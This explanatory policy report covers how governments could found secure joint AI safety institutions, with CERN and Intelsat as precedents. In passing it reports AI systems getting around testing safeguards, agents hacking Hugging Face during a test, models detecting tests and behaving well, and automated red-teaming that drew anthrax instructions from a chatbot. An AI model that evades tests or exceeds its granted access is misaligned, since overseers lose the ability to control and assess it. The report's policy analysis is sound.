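# How governments set up secure AI safety research institutions with several parties, and how long it takes

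## What a secure multi-party AI safety research institution is

A secure multi-party AI safety research institution is a body that two or more governments, sometimes with companies, fund, staff or oversee together. It studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, by accident or through misuse, and how to prevent that harm. It also protects the models it studies, and any findings an attacker could use, from theft.

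As of December 2026, Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries have national AI safety institutes (AISIs), government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Many of them belong to a ten-member network, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed in September and the President of the Republic of Finland published, asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution. No public announcement or press report seems to describe a secure AI safety laboratory that several governments run jointly, though a secret one would not have been announced or reported.

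The nearest thing to such an institution is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), though none of the accounts cited here describes it as a safety laboratory or a secure one. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), published by the Élysée, the French president's office, lists its initiators as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. EFAI is to have its own laboratory. It plans to study models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and its founders want open science, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the motive is to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

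Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab can be called multi-party because it combines government money with support from the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. However, only one state set it up, and it works on disease. Its first tasks include detecting outbreaks early and developing vaccines faster, according to the government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security in October 2026. In their statement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain: UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, they promise better information sharing and say they will explore staff exchanges, but they don't mention a joint laboratory.

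### Five countries and one dangerous model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers needed to run it. A thief who copies the weights and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission. Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it.

Suppose a company has trained, but not released, a model that can break into the software that runs hospitals and power grids. Five governments want to know how dangerous the model is and whether any safeguard would work, so each sends ten researchers to a joint team. The fifty researchers need to work closely with the model, but they must not take copies home, their governments must not use the visit to catch up with the developer, and outside spies must not get in through the team.

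*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes how technology could leak from an "AI Safety Project", a large international research body with its own computers and engineers and with models that developers agree to share. A researcher with access to the weights can copy them. One who can only query the model can collect many of its answers and train an imitation on them. A researcher who copies nothing can still learn the model's architecture and training process, and help a laboratory in their own country build something similar. Good security makes files harder to copy but does very little to stop researchers from using what they remember.

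The findings also need protection. A 2026 New York Times report, reprinted in The Indian Express, describes a team at Britain's AI Security Institute sending a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gives instructions for making anthrax. This method is dangerous until the developer fixes the fault. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

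One remedy is to keep the model on the developer's computers and let the team use it only through an API, which sends requests to the model and returns its replies. Ho and colleagues think this is enough for designing evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. They think mechanistic interpretability needs more access, because it tries to trace which computations inside a model produce its behaviour and so requires the weights. However, an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, on a "CERN for AI", a body modelled on the European physics laboratory, reports a worry among researchers that people who design evaluations may also need to be able to copy the model.

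The British experience gives Ho and colleagues some support. The institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, yet they have found major safety gaps in every one they tested. But attacks from outside are much better at showing that a safeguard fails than at showing that it holds, so the five governments would learn rather little if the joint team attacked the model for a month and found nothing.

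Ho and colleagues suggest, as does Chatham House, that interpretability researchers may be able to work on older, less sensitive models. That would help a general research programme a good deal but the five-country team much less, because the danger that worries the governments exists only in the newest model. Some members would eventually have to look inside it, and each additional person who does adds to the risk. The founders could split the information so that few people see all of it, which Ho and colleagues also propose, but then fewer people could check the results. There may be no way to have both full scientific scrutiny and full secrecy, and the founders have to decide how much of each to give up.

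### Testing, research and verification

People often use these words loosely, and founders who do so may build the wrong institution. Testing means measuring what a particular model can do and whether its safeguards work. For example, the British institute measured how quickly models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. A government learns about those models from the result, which may be out of date within months.

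Research aims at knowledge that outlasts the model under study, such as why models behave as they do, which training methods make them more reliable, and how to tell whether a model has recognised a test and changed its behaviour. The British institute works on that last question too, so one body can do both testing and research. But a tester can often manage with a few weeks of access to a finished product, while a researcher may want the weights, older versions of the model, details of its training and computers for new experiments.

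Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a government or company is doing what it promised. It checks conduct, so a company with a perfectly safe model can still fail. Ho and colleagues assign this work to a separate governance organisation and say it could range from self-reporting to more intrusive inspections of large data centres.

A developer will probably tell visiting scientists less if it expects them to report its breaches, which is a practical reason to keep inspection separate from research. The separation can't be complete, because inspectors need measuring tools and safety researchers are the people most likely to invent them.

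### What the governments must supply

Such an institution first needs a mandate, a written statement of what it may do and whom it answers to. The British institute has no regulatory power, so it can find and report a fault but cannot order a company to fix it. A body with several members also needs a legal form that all of them accept. Chatham House points out that CERN's convention makes it an intergovernmental organisation, with privileges and immunities that give it more protection from political pressure than a national laboratory could have.

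Published funding totals need careful reading because they cover different periods and some include non-cash support, such as computing time, which cannot pay guards or cryptographers. The British institute has £360 million of government backing, while its American counterpart is to receive about $10 million in 2026, a large gap even though the first figure is a total and the second covers a single year. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the companies are providing credits for computing and for the use of their models, along with access and technical support. EFAI's first phase is supposed to mobilise more than €1 billion. Private partners account for €800 million of that over five years, through funding, computing time and engineering help, and the announcement does not say how much the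 laboratory will receive in cash.

Recruiting staff is harder than the funding suggests. The British institute had roughly 100 employees in 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Employees below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Ho and colleagues warn that every good safety researcher who joins a public institution may be one fewer inside the companies that build the models. They suggest dual appointments, but these are awkward in a secure institution because they put people with a second employer close to the secrets of that employer's competitors.

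Researchers need computing power to run models and experiments. The seven EFAI governments are considering 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Libnanews notes that the usefulness of this computing time depends on which machines the states offer and whether they can group enough chips for the most demanding experiments. The founders have not settled the sites or each state's share. The sites matter even more for a secure laboratory, because using spare hours at several national computing centres would mean sending the model weights to each one.

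However well funded an institution is, it can get access to a company's model only if the developer agrees. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. It published findings six days after the announcement. A company can therefore grant access quickly when it wants to, and can choose which governments receive it. A multi-party institution would need an agreement covering staff from all its members, including those the developer would not have chosen. Chatham House compares AI with aerospace, where the law requires firms to share safety information. Without such a duty, a public institution depends on what companies are willing to tell it.

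The protected site includes buildings, computers, networks and rules about who may enter and what they may take out. RAND, an American research organisation, defines five levels of security for model weights, from stopping amateur attackers to stopping the most capable states. The leaders who signed the Call for Control noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A laboratory that studies such systems must therefore contain them, as well as guard against outsiders and its own staff.

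Oversight means that someone outside the management can find out what the institution does and correct it. Under EFAI's plan, a consortium of states is the laboratory's shareholder and oversees it, while the laboratory hires researchers, chooses projects and divides the computing time among them. A secure institution needs overseers who are allowed to see secret work, which raises the question of whether every member's overseers should be allowed to see all of it. Chatham House warns that large technology firms could capture a public body that depends on them for models and expertise.

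### Measuring founding time

Founding time is the time from the first official proposal to a stated milestone. The proposal must come from a government or from someone with authority to speak for one, so the paper by Ho and colleagues does not count. The figure is almost meaningless unless the milestone is named. The table follows an invented Joint Model Laboratory through seven milestones.

| Milestone | What has happened | Invented date | Months since first proposal |
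|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | A government officially suggests the institution | January 2027 | 0 |
| Political decision | The governments commit themselves to founding it | September 2027 | 8 |
| Signature | Their representatives sign the founding agreement | June 2028 | 17 |
| First staff | The first employees start work | September 2028 | 20 |
| First result | The institution delivers its first finding or test | May 2029 | 28 |
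| Entry into force | The treaty becomes binding, usually after enough states have ratified it | February 2030 | 37 |
| Full operation | The planned staff and equipment are doing the planned work | January 2032 | 60 |

One writer counts from signature to the first result and reports that the laboratory took 11 months. Another counts from the first proposal to full operation and reports that it took five years. Both use correct dates, but a government that needs answers about a model next year will badly underestimate the time required if it reads only the first account.

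The order can vary. In the invented case, staff arrive 17 months before the treaty enters into force because the founders signed an interim agreement that lets work begin early. A national institute may not need a treaty, in which case there is no entry into force. "Full operation" is the vaguest of the seven because founders change their plans and managers are inclined to announce success.

Institutes that start at the same time can develop at different speeds. The British and American institutes were created one day apart in November 2023. In April 2024, according to TIME's *U.S., U.K. Will Partner to Safety Test AI*, the responsible British minister, Michelle Donelan, described Britain's as "up and running and fully functioning" and the American one as still getting established. She was praising her own institute, but the difference in funding at the time, £100 million against $10 million,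 makes her description believable.

When the seven governments launched EFAI on 2 December 2026, they had reached a political decision but had yet to choose a director, set up the two legal entities or reserve the computing time. Operations were due to begin in the second quarter of 2027. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had expected a European Frontier AI Initiative to launch in the first quarter of 2026. This appears to be the same project under an earlier name. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February 2026.

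## Deciding what the institution is for

Founders have to settle the institution's purpose first, because it determines who can join, what the staff may see and how much the site has to keep secret. A body that summarises published science can admit every country, but one that trains frontier models can't do so without giving all of them access to a dangerous technology.

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies could perform for AI, from building consensus about its risks to controlling the chips and data that go into it. Most proposals would give an institution one or more of five jobs.

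| Job | Access | Secrecy | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising science | Published papers, plus whatever companies volunteer | Very little | Any state that wants to join |
| Testing models | Unreleased models, at least through an API | High for dangerous findings until the developer fixes the fault | A few states that developers and their home governments trust |
| Researching safety methods | Many computers and, for some of the work, weights and training details | High for weights, low for most methods | Few states at first, more later |
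| Inspecting others | Data centres, records and staff | High, to protect the secrets of the party under inspection | Every state with something to inspect, including rivals |
| Building frontier models | Chips, electricity, data, engineers and the full weights | The highest of all | States that will pay and will accept limits on use |

Membership causes much of the difficulty. Testing and research can start with a handful of friendly states, but inspection mostly can't, because the state that members most want to inspect may well be outside the group. Ho and colleagues think small groups may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that a group of like-minded countries may find it harder to enlist others later. Founders who plan to do research now and inspections in five years should therefore ask whether a rival state would ever admit inspectors from a group it doesn't belong to.

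Access also depends on the developer's home government. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with an American directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The US government also stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, and lifted that block only on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A joint laboratory with staff from five countries would probably have lost access to its best American models immediately. Jobs that need unreleased models therefore require a promise from the developer's home government as well as the developer's consent.

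### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues give the fullest design for a joint research body, which they call the AI Safety Project. Like CERN and ITER, the international fusion project, it would bring leading researchers together and give them equipment that few of them could otherwise use. Unlike CERN, it need not be purely intergovernmental, because much of the expertise is in companies and charities.

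The economic argument for the Project is that safety research is a public good. If Canada pays to discover a better way of controlling AI systems, Japan benefits too, so each country is tempted to let another pay. A joint fund reduces that temptation. Ho and colleagues also hope the Project's stature would attract good scientists who would otherwise work on something else, which would increase the total amount of safety research rather than just move it.

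They expect the governments and companies most worried about the risks, such as the British and US governments, to start the Project. In the long run they want broad membership, so that developers around the world accept the results. The Project would publish its safety findings. As a reward for joining, members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

The leaks described earlier are an obstacle to this. Weights and training methods are among a developer's most valuable assets, and Ho and colleagues doubt that companies will readily agree to share enough of them. They suggest restricting membership as one remedy, but they also want to broaden it. The institution could perhaps restrict membership at first and broaden it later, with a few trusted members doing the sensitive work while everyone else receives the published methods. However, a country that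 can never see the evidence has less reason to believe the conclusions.

Ho and colleagues worry about drawing researchers away from companies partly because of where safety research works best. Someone who sits beside the engineers training a model learns how they build it, what goes wrong and which fixes they have already tried. If that person moves to an international campus, the knowledge starts to go out of date. Ho and colleagues think the problem may shrink if AI safety becomes a profession separate from development, as auditing is separate from running a company (the comparison isn't theirs). The British institute's record gives some reason for optimism, but it is easier to find faults from outside than to invent training methods, and the Project's main purpose is to invent methods.

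Ho and colleagues are lukewarm about their own design. In their table matching functions to goals, they give safety research only a "maybe" for making AI development safe, while building consensus and setting standards each get a "yes". They conclude that it remains to be seen whether the Project is the best way to make technical progress. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI at the time, so they knew first-hand how companies feel about sharing their models.

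### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The first argument for a "CERN for AI" is that frontier research needs more computing power than most countries can buy, just as particle physics needed accelerators that no single European country wanted to pay for. By pooling their money, governments could give public scientists equipment that matches what AI companies have, and use it to study questions that no company has a commercial reason to answer. The idea also has political appeal, because ministers prefer announcing new projects to announcing bans.

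A "secure AI safety research institution" can mean at least four things. It can be a safety laboratory like the AI Safety Project, a public institute that tests companies' models, a shared laboratory that builds models so that its members need not depend on American or Chinese ones, or a single worldwide project that absorbs the leading companies. Governments could agree to set up an institution while each wanting a different kind. They would discover the disagreement when they came to buy computers, because a testing institute needs a small fraction of the computing power that a competitor to OpenAI needs.

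In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Frazier (2024) supports international research but doubts that CERN is the right model. He wants a cycle in which researchers identify risks and give regulators recommendations based on their findings, and regulators then fund research into whatever is still unknown. His example is car safety. American insurers and officials collect reports of accidents, engineers use the reports to design crash tests, and regulators use the tests to update their standards. This cycle started only after decades of road deaths, and Frazier would like AI research to start sooner.

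Frazier argues that such research needs money, expertise and independence, and that national bodies don't have enough of any of them. But he thinks CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions, and that particle physics differs from AI research, which is spread across many places. He prefers something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists periodically assess the state of climate science. AI experts would meet at fixed intervals and agree on what current systems can do and what threats they pose. This would cost less and fit the way AI researchers already work. He admits that neither model fits perfectly.

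Frazier's own example weakens his argument somewhat, because the American insurers' institute runs its own crash tests instead of convening experts to summarise existing research. If AI risk research needs expensive computers and data, as Frazier says, a panel without either can only report on research that others have done. Ho and colleagues point out that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas the literature on the risks of advanced AI was thin when they wrote in 2023. Companies and safety institutes also hold much of the best evidence about the newest models, and they don't publish all of it.

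The UN has since set up something close to what Frazier wanted. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. The panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test run, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The panel responded quickly to an incident from the same summer and didn't need a secure building to do so. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the occasion to encourage experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, which can summarise what they know only if they are willing to share it (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

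### The objection that enforcement is the shortage

A harsher objection is that the world lacks enforcement, and that a new research centre would be a distraction. If a catastrophe could come within a few years, a laboratory may open too late to matter. Once open, it would have no power over companies, so they would have the same incentives to hurry. Governments would most likely fund a new developer that trails the leading companies by two or three generations. An effort that might really help would require those companies to pause and merge into one project, which their chief executives would never accept.

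People who reason this way want governments to agree on "red lines", things no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate to check compliance. They note that the European Union passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold. More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for international red lines by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. However, a person can support red lines without opposing a laboratory.

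One reply is that inspectors need a test before they can apply a rule. Governments can easily write "no company may train a model that could escape human control", but an inspector then has to separate the models that could escape from those that couldn't, even when a model detects the test and behaves well because of it. Nobody has a fully reliable test of that kind, so somebody has to invent one. Nuclear control also fits the "rules first" order poorly, since governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature.

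These replies don't fully answer the objection, because some useful measures need no new science, such as disconnecting a dangerous model from outside networks while testing it. CNA reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. If he is right, a duty to follow known engineering practice would have prevented many of them, and a laboratory would have added little.

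Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, and that Europe and the United States could act now by enforcing their existing laws, including those against hacking. This objection applies to a red-lines treaty at least as much as to a laboratory.

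The enforcement objection seems decisive against proposals to set up a laboratory instead of rules. It is much weaker against a modest laboratory that supplies regulators and inspectors with tests. Running a laboratory and making rules compete for the attention of the same few ministers and diplomats, but they need rather different staff and budgets.

### One consortium that builds advanced AI

The most ambitious proposal would let one institution build advanced AI and forbid everyone else to do so. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The member states would enforce a worldwide moratorium on other advanced development, run the consortium under tight security and share the benefits. Companies could still build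 narrower systems.

A developer that finds a worrying fault has a reason to ignore it if a rival might release a similar model next month. Without rivals, the MAGIC consortium could stop for a year to investigate. It would also resolve both of Ho and colleagues' worries about the Safety Project, because the safety researchers would work in the same building as the engineers and would not need anyone else's permission to see the weights.

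Almost all of the benefit comes from the moratorium, however, because without it MAGIC would be one more competing AI developer. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible. Governments would have to detect forbidden training runs in every country with enough chips, so MAGIC would need a powerful inspectorate before a laboratory. The consortium would also gather the world's most valuable model weights in one place and give its controllers a technology that nobody else could match.

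Some people want a new developer anyway. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) urges middle-sized economies, which it calls "AI bridge powers", to pool their computing, energy, talent and data and build competitive frontier models together. It describes the alternatives as depending on whichever states control the leading systems, or limiting their use of AI and falling behind. After the American directive of June, the fear of dependence is easy to understand, but it is a fear about power and prosperity. Founders who share it should not expect their institution to make AI safer just because governments own it.

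A body with a safety mandate can also drift into building AI models through a series of sensible steps. Suppose a foreign government cuts off the five-country team's access to the newest model. The researchers propose to train their own model, only to study it. It has to resemble frontier models for the results to apply to them, so the laboratory buys more chips and hires engineers from industry. The model turns out to write excellent software. The finance ministries, which have funded the laboratory for four years, ask whether companies in their countries might use it.

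An institution can move from safety research into AI development without anyone breaking its mandate at any one moment, and the boundary is hard to police because some research serves both. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful as a product. Ho and colleagues describe the opposite path, in which their "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that develops AI and shares access to it, grows into a leading centre of safety research. The two kinds of work need much the same people and machines, so an institution set up for one can take up the other without much rebuilding.

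Drift towards building models isn't inevitable. In 2023 Ho and colleagues thought that Britain's proposed Foundation Model Taskforce might research safety or even develop frontier models. It became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models that companies have built. This is only one case, and the British institute has had unusually good access to those models, so it has had less reason than most to build its own. Founders who worry about drift could use the agreement to limit the size of the models that the institution may train, and require a unanimous vote to raise the limit.

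### What leaders and scientists asked for in 2026

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control on 21 September. According to the text on the Finnish president's website, the signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for evaluations by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

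The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The next day President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Call creates no agency, defines no thresholds and binds nobody (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). An inspection body could hardly work without America and China, because their companies build most of the models it would inspect.

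Some of the absentees were willing to cooperate in other ways. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. In November British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations. In it they agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do.

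On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter. CNA reports that they want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. They also want developers to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Six technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House a month earlier, and the scientists argue that voluntary commitments are not enough.

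OpenAI made a national proposal in June and an international one later. The June blueprint calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, to carry out mandatory evaluations of the most capable models. CAISI could recommend remedies but not approve or block a release, according to a summary quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

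OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, urges the United States to lead work on international standards. National AI safety institutes would develop common benchmarks and risk assessments, including measures of how far AI has begun to automate AI research. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that these standards would not automatically bring in licensing or compulsory review before release. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that limit because it sells models, but some people outside the company also defend it because they think a testing agency shouldn't quietly turn into a licensing agency.

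Both governments and companies took part in the Paris Call of 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Britain, Japan, Canada and Norway among the participants, along with the American treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. The signatories agreed to develop a common evaluation framework, drawing on the existing network of safety institutes, and to put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They also promised better early warning of serious incidents.

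The Call for Control is therefore a request for a standards and inspection body, and the scientists' letter is mostly a request for a standards body. The Paris Call and OpenAI's two proposals concern testing and standards. None of these documents includes a proposal for a joint laboratory to invent safety methods, though OpenAI's suggestion that national institutes develop benchmarks together comes closest. An advocate of a secure research institution can't treat any of them as a mandate, but can fairly argue that they all depend on tests and safeguards that scientists have yet to perfect.

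### A test for founders

Before choosing among the five jobs, a founder can ask which decision the institution's results will change and who must act on them. In the example of the five governments and the model that can break into hospitals and power grids, the governments' team shows after two months that the developer's safeguard fails.

If the decision is whether to release the model, the developer or its home government must act, and neither has promised to. OpenAI's June blueprint has the same gap within a single country. A commentator quoted by thezvi found it unclear what should happen if CAISI judges a model too dangerous to release. Founders who want to influence releases need a binding commitment from the developer or its government before they need a laboratory. Without one, the five could still agree to keep an unsafe model out of their own markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future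 of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to do this to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. The threat works only if the five markets are large enough to matter to the company.

If the decision is how to defend hospitals and power grids, the five governments can act without anyone's permission, and the developer doesn't have to change its plans. Weeks before the model's release, the governments need precise findings about how it attacks and a secure way to pass those findings to the people who run the systems. This calls for a small testing body with few members and very good secrecy.

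A founder who can say only that the results will inform the debate and that policymakers in general should take note would probably do better to pay for a panel of experts, which costs far less and doesn't require security guards.

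## Writing the founding agreement: CERN, Intelsat and ITER

Once founders agree on the institution's purpose, they have to choose what kind of document to sign. A memorandum of understanding, like the British and Norwegian statement on AI of November 2026, records what governments intend to do and usually creates no legal duties. A full treaty creates a permanent institution and binds its members in international law. An interim agreement is also legally a treaty, but it covers a smaller programme or a shorter period, so governments can accept it sooner and start work while they negotiate the rest.

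| | Memorandum | Interim agreement | Full treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it binds | Usually nothing in law, only reputations | Members, to a limited programme and budget | Members, to a permanent institution and its running costs |
| Who approves it | A minister or the head of an agency | The government, and in some countries parliament | The government signs, and usually ratifies after parliament agrees |
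| How a member leaves | It stops cooperating, or gives short notice | Intelsat, 1964: three months' notice, after paying its debts | CERN, 1953: no notice until the treaty has been in force for seven years |

Countries differ in how they approve binding agreements. American presidents, for example, conclude many of them without the two-thirds Senate vote that a formal treaty needs. Governments also sometimes put binding promises in a document they call a memorandum, so whether a document is binding depends more on its wording than on its title.

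A memorandum is enough for exchanging test methods but is a weak basis for a joint laboratory, because it doesn't normally create a body that can hire staff, own a building or sue a contractor. One member has to do these things for the others, and that member's courts and security services then control the site.

### How CERN started before its treaty did

CERN began with a proposal too vague to serve as a plan. In December 1949 Raoul Dautry, head of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie at a cultural conference in Lausanne. De Broglie wanted European states to create a laboratory with more money than any one of them could provide, but he didn't mention nuclear physics. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) is an insider's history, written by the director of one of the laboratory's planning groups.

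In June 1950 UNESCO's members met in Florence and authorised its director-general to help set up regional research centres, but gave him too little money for a serious design study. The Italian, French and Belgian governments then pledged about $10,000 between them.

Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural science, used the authority from Florence to pick scientists himself and have them report to him. The normal procedure was to ask governments for official delegates and let them negotiate. During 1951 the scientists chose two machines, an accelerator as powerful as any in the world and a smaller, more conventional one that would let physicists start experiments early. They also proposed a cheap provisional organisation to do the planning. When government delegates met in December 1951, they had a complete agenda.

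Nine governments then signed the provisional agreement on 15 February 1952, and Belgium and Norway had joined them by early May. The text, *Agreement constituting a Council of Representatives of European States* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1952), required only five states and promises of $100,000 for the agreement to enter into force. Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed without requiring ratification, France and Sweden ratified, and the agreement took effect on 2 May, eleven weeks after the signing.

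States whose ratification was still pending could sit on the council and take part in all its work. Members could also contribute in kind, so Denmark offered the use of its Institute of Theoretical Physics in Copenhagen. Britain remained an observer but still contributed money.

The provisional council was formally allowed to make plans, do theoretical research and draft a permanent convention. It had legal personality in its members' territory, so it could sign contracts and employ people. It appointed five senior officers at its first session, and in October 1952 it chose Geneva over Copenhagen, Arnhem and a site near Paris. By the end of March 1953 it had about 70 staff.

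Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, and ratification took another fifteen months. Although the council was legally still supervising a loose group of planners, it hired an architect, moved engineers to Geneva and started digging on 17 May 1954, more than four months before the convention entered into force on 29 September. Kowarski admits that all this work would have been wasted if ratification had failed. However, the provisional body had spent only about 3.7 million Swiss francs since May 1952, less than 3% of the estimated cost of CERN's first seven years.

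The smaller accelerator started in 1957. Engineers began planning the large one, the proton synchrotron, in 1952 and completed it more than seven years later, in November 1959. If they had waited for the convention, they would have started over two years later. Kowarski may have favored this method because he helped to invent it, but the dates support him. At CERN the legal work and the engineering mostly happened at the same time, and the engineering took longer.

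The method had two weaknesses. The 1952 agreement was due to expire after eighteen months, in November 1953, so the members had to sign a supplementary agreement to keep the council in existence. And when the convention entered into force, the provisional council's property had no proper owner for eight days, until the permanent council met. During that time the secretary-general, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, was solely responsible for it.

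Eight days of confusion over who was responsible for CERN's drawings and workshop tools did no harm, but similar confusion over a frontier model's weights would be alarming. A provisional AI laboratory could safely get most of the head start CERN had by recruiting and vetting staff, designing the building and ordering the computers. It should probably not accept any weights until its members have binding duties to protect them.

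### One state, one vote

CERN's original convention, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), gives each member state one vote on the council. A simple majority decides most questions. Appointing the director and setting the scale of contributions require the approval of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a state from outside the founding group requires the approval of every member.

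After a transitional period, CERN members pay in proportion to their average national income over the latest three years with available figures. Under the original rules, no state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. In a council of twelve, a state at that limit paid a quarter of the cost and had about 8% of the votes.

Large states accepted one vote among twelve partly because none of them already owned what CERN was going to build. They also did not have to fund activities beyond the basic programme, though they could not take part in an activity, or usually vote on it, unless they funded it. A government that already has the best AI developers on its territory would give up much more by accepting a single vote.

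Every member of CERN has to accept an amendment to the main text of its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). This can take years. According to the edition on CERN's website, the council recommended a set of amendments in December 1967, and they entered into force in January 1971. The council can change the financial protocol, an annex to the convention, by a two-thirds vote. Founders of an AI institution should use an annex of this kind for anything that will become outdated quickly, such as a limit on the size of the models it may train. If they think a two-thirds vote makes such a limit too easy to raise, they can require a unanimous council vote, which is still much faster than going back to every parliament.

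The convention also bars CERN from "work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A state may withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. Because CERN has no secret research to protect, its members can much more easily accept a rule that gives each state one vote.

Kowarski explains that atomic energy attracted public money after the war, but also brought secrecy and made governments want to work alone. The founders therefore chose high-energy physics, which was far enough from uranium fission to avoid its secrets and near enough for any joint success to help the members' national programmes. Because they avoided secrecy by choosing a different subject, CERN is a poor precedent for a laboratory that has to study dangerous models, but a better one for the part of AI safety research that can use older models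 and publish everything.

### Intelsat's quick bargain

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites, resembles AI more closely in one way, because a single country had most of the technology. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the United States came to share it. President Kennedy committed the country to a global satellite system in May 1961, mainly to win a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race. In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to build the system with other nations. American, European, Canadian, Japanese and Australian negotiators held an exploratory meeting in Rome in February 1964, and governments began signing an agreement on 20 August.

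The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published in the UK Treaty Series in 1966) entered into force on the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments to sign without reserving the right to approve it later. A government that reserved that right could apply the agreement provisionally in the meantime. If it neither approved nor applied the agreement within nine months, its signature lapsed. This deadline seems a good idea for an AI institution, since it gives slow parliaments time to approve without delaying the other governments.

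MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons for the speed. The American government was in a hurry. It also had few partners to negotiate with, especially since the Europeans bargained as a bloc. The Americans kept the UN out, partly because they feared Soviet delay and partly because developing countries would want one vote per nation. The negotiators also put off their hardest disagreements by promising to write a permanent agreement later. The Europeans expected to have better technology by then, and so a stronger bargaining position.

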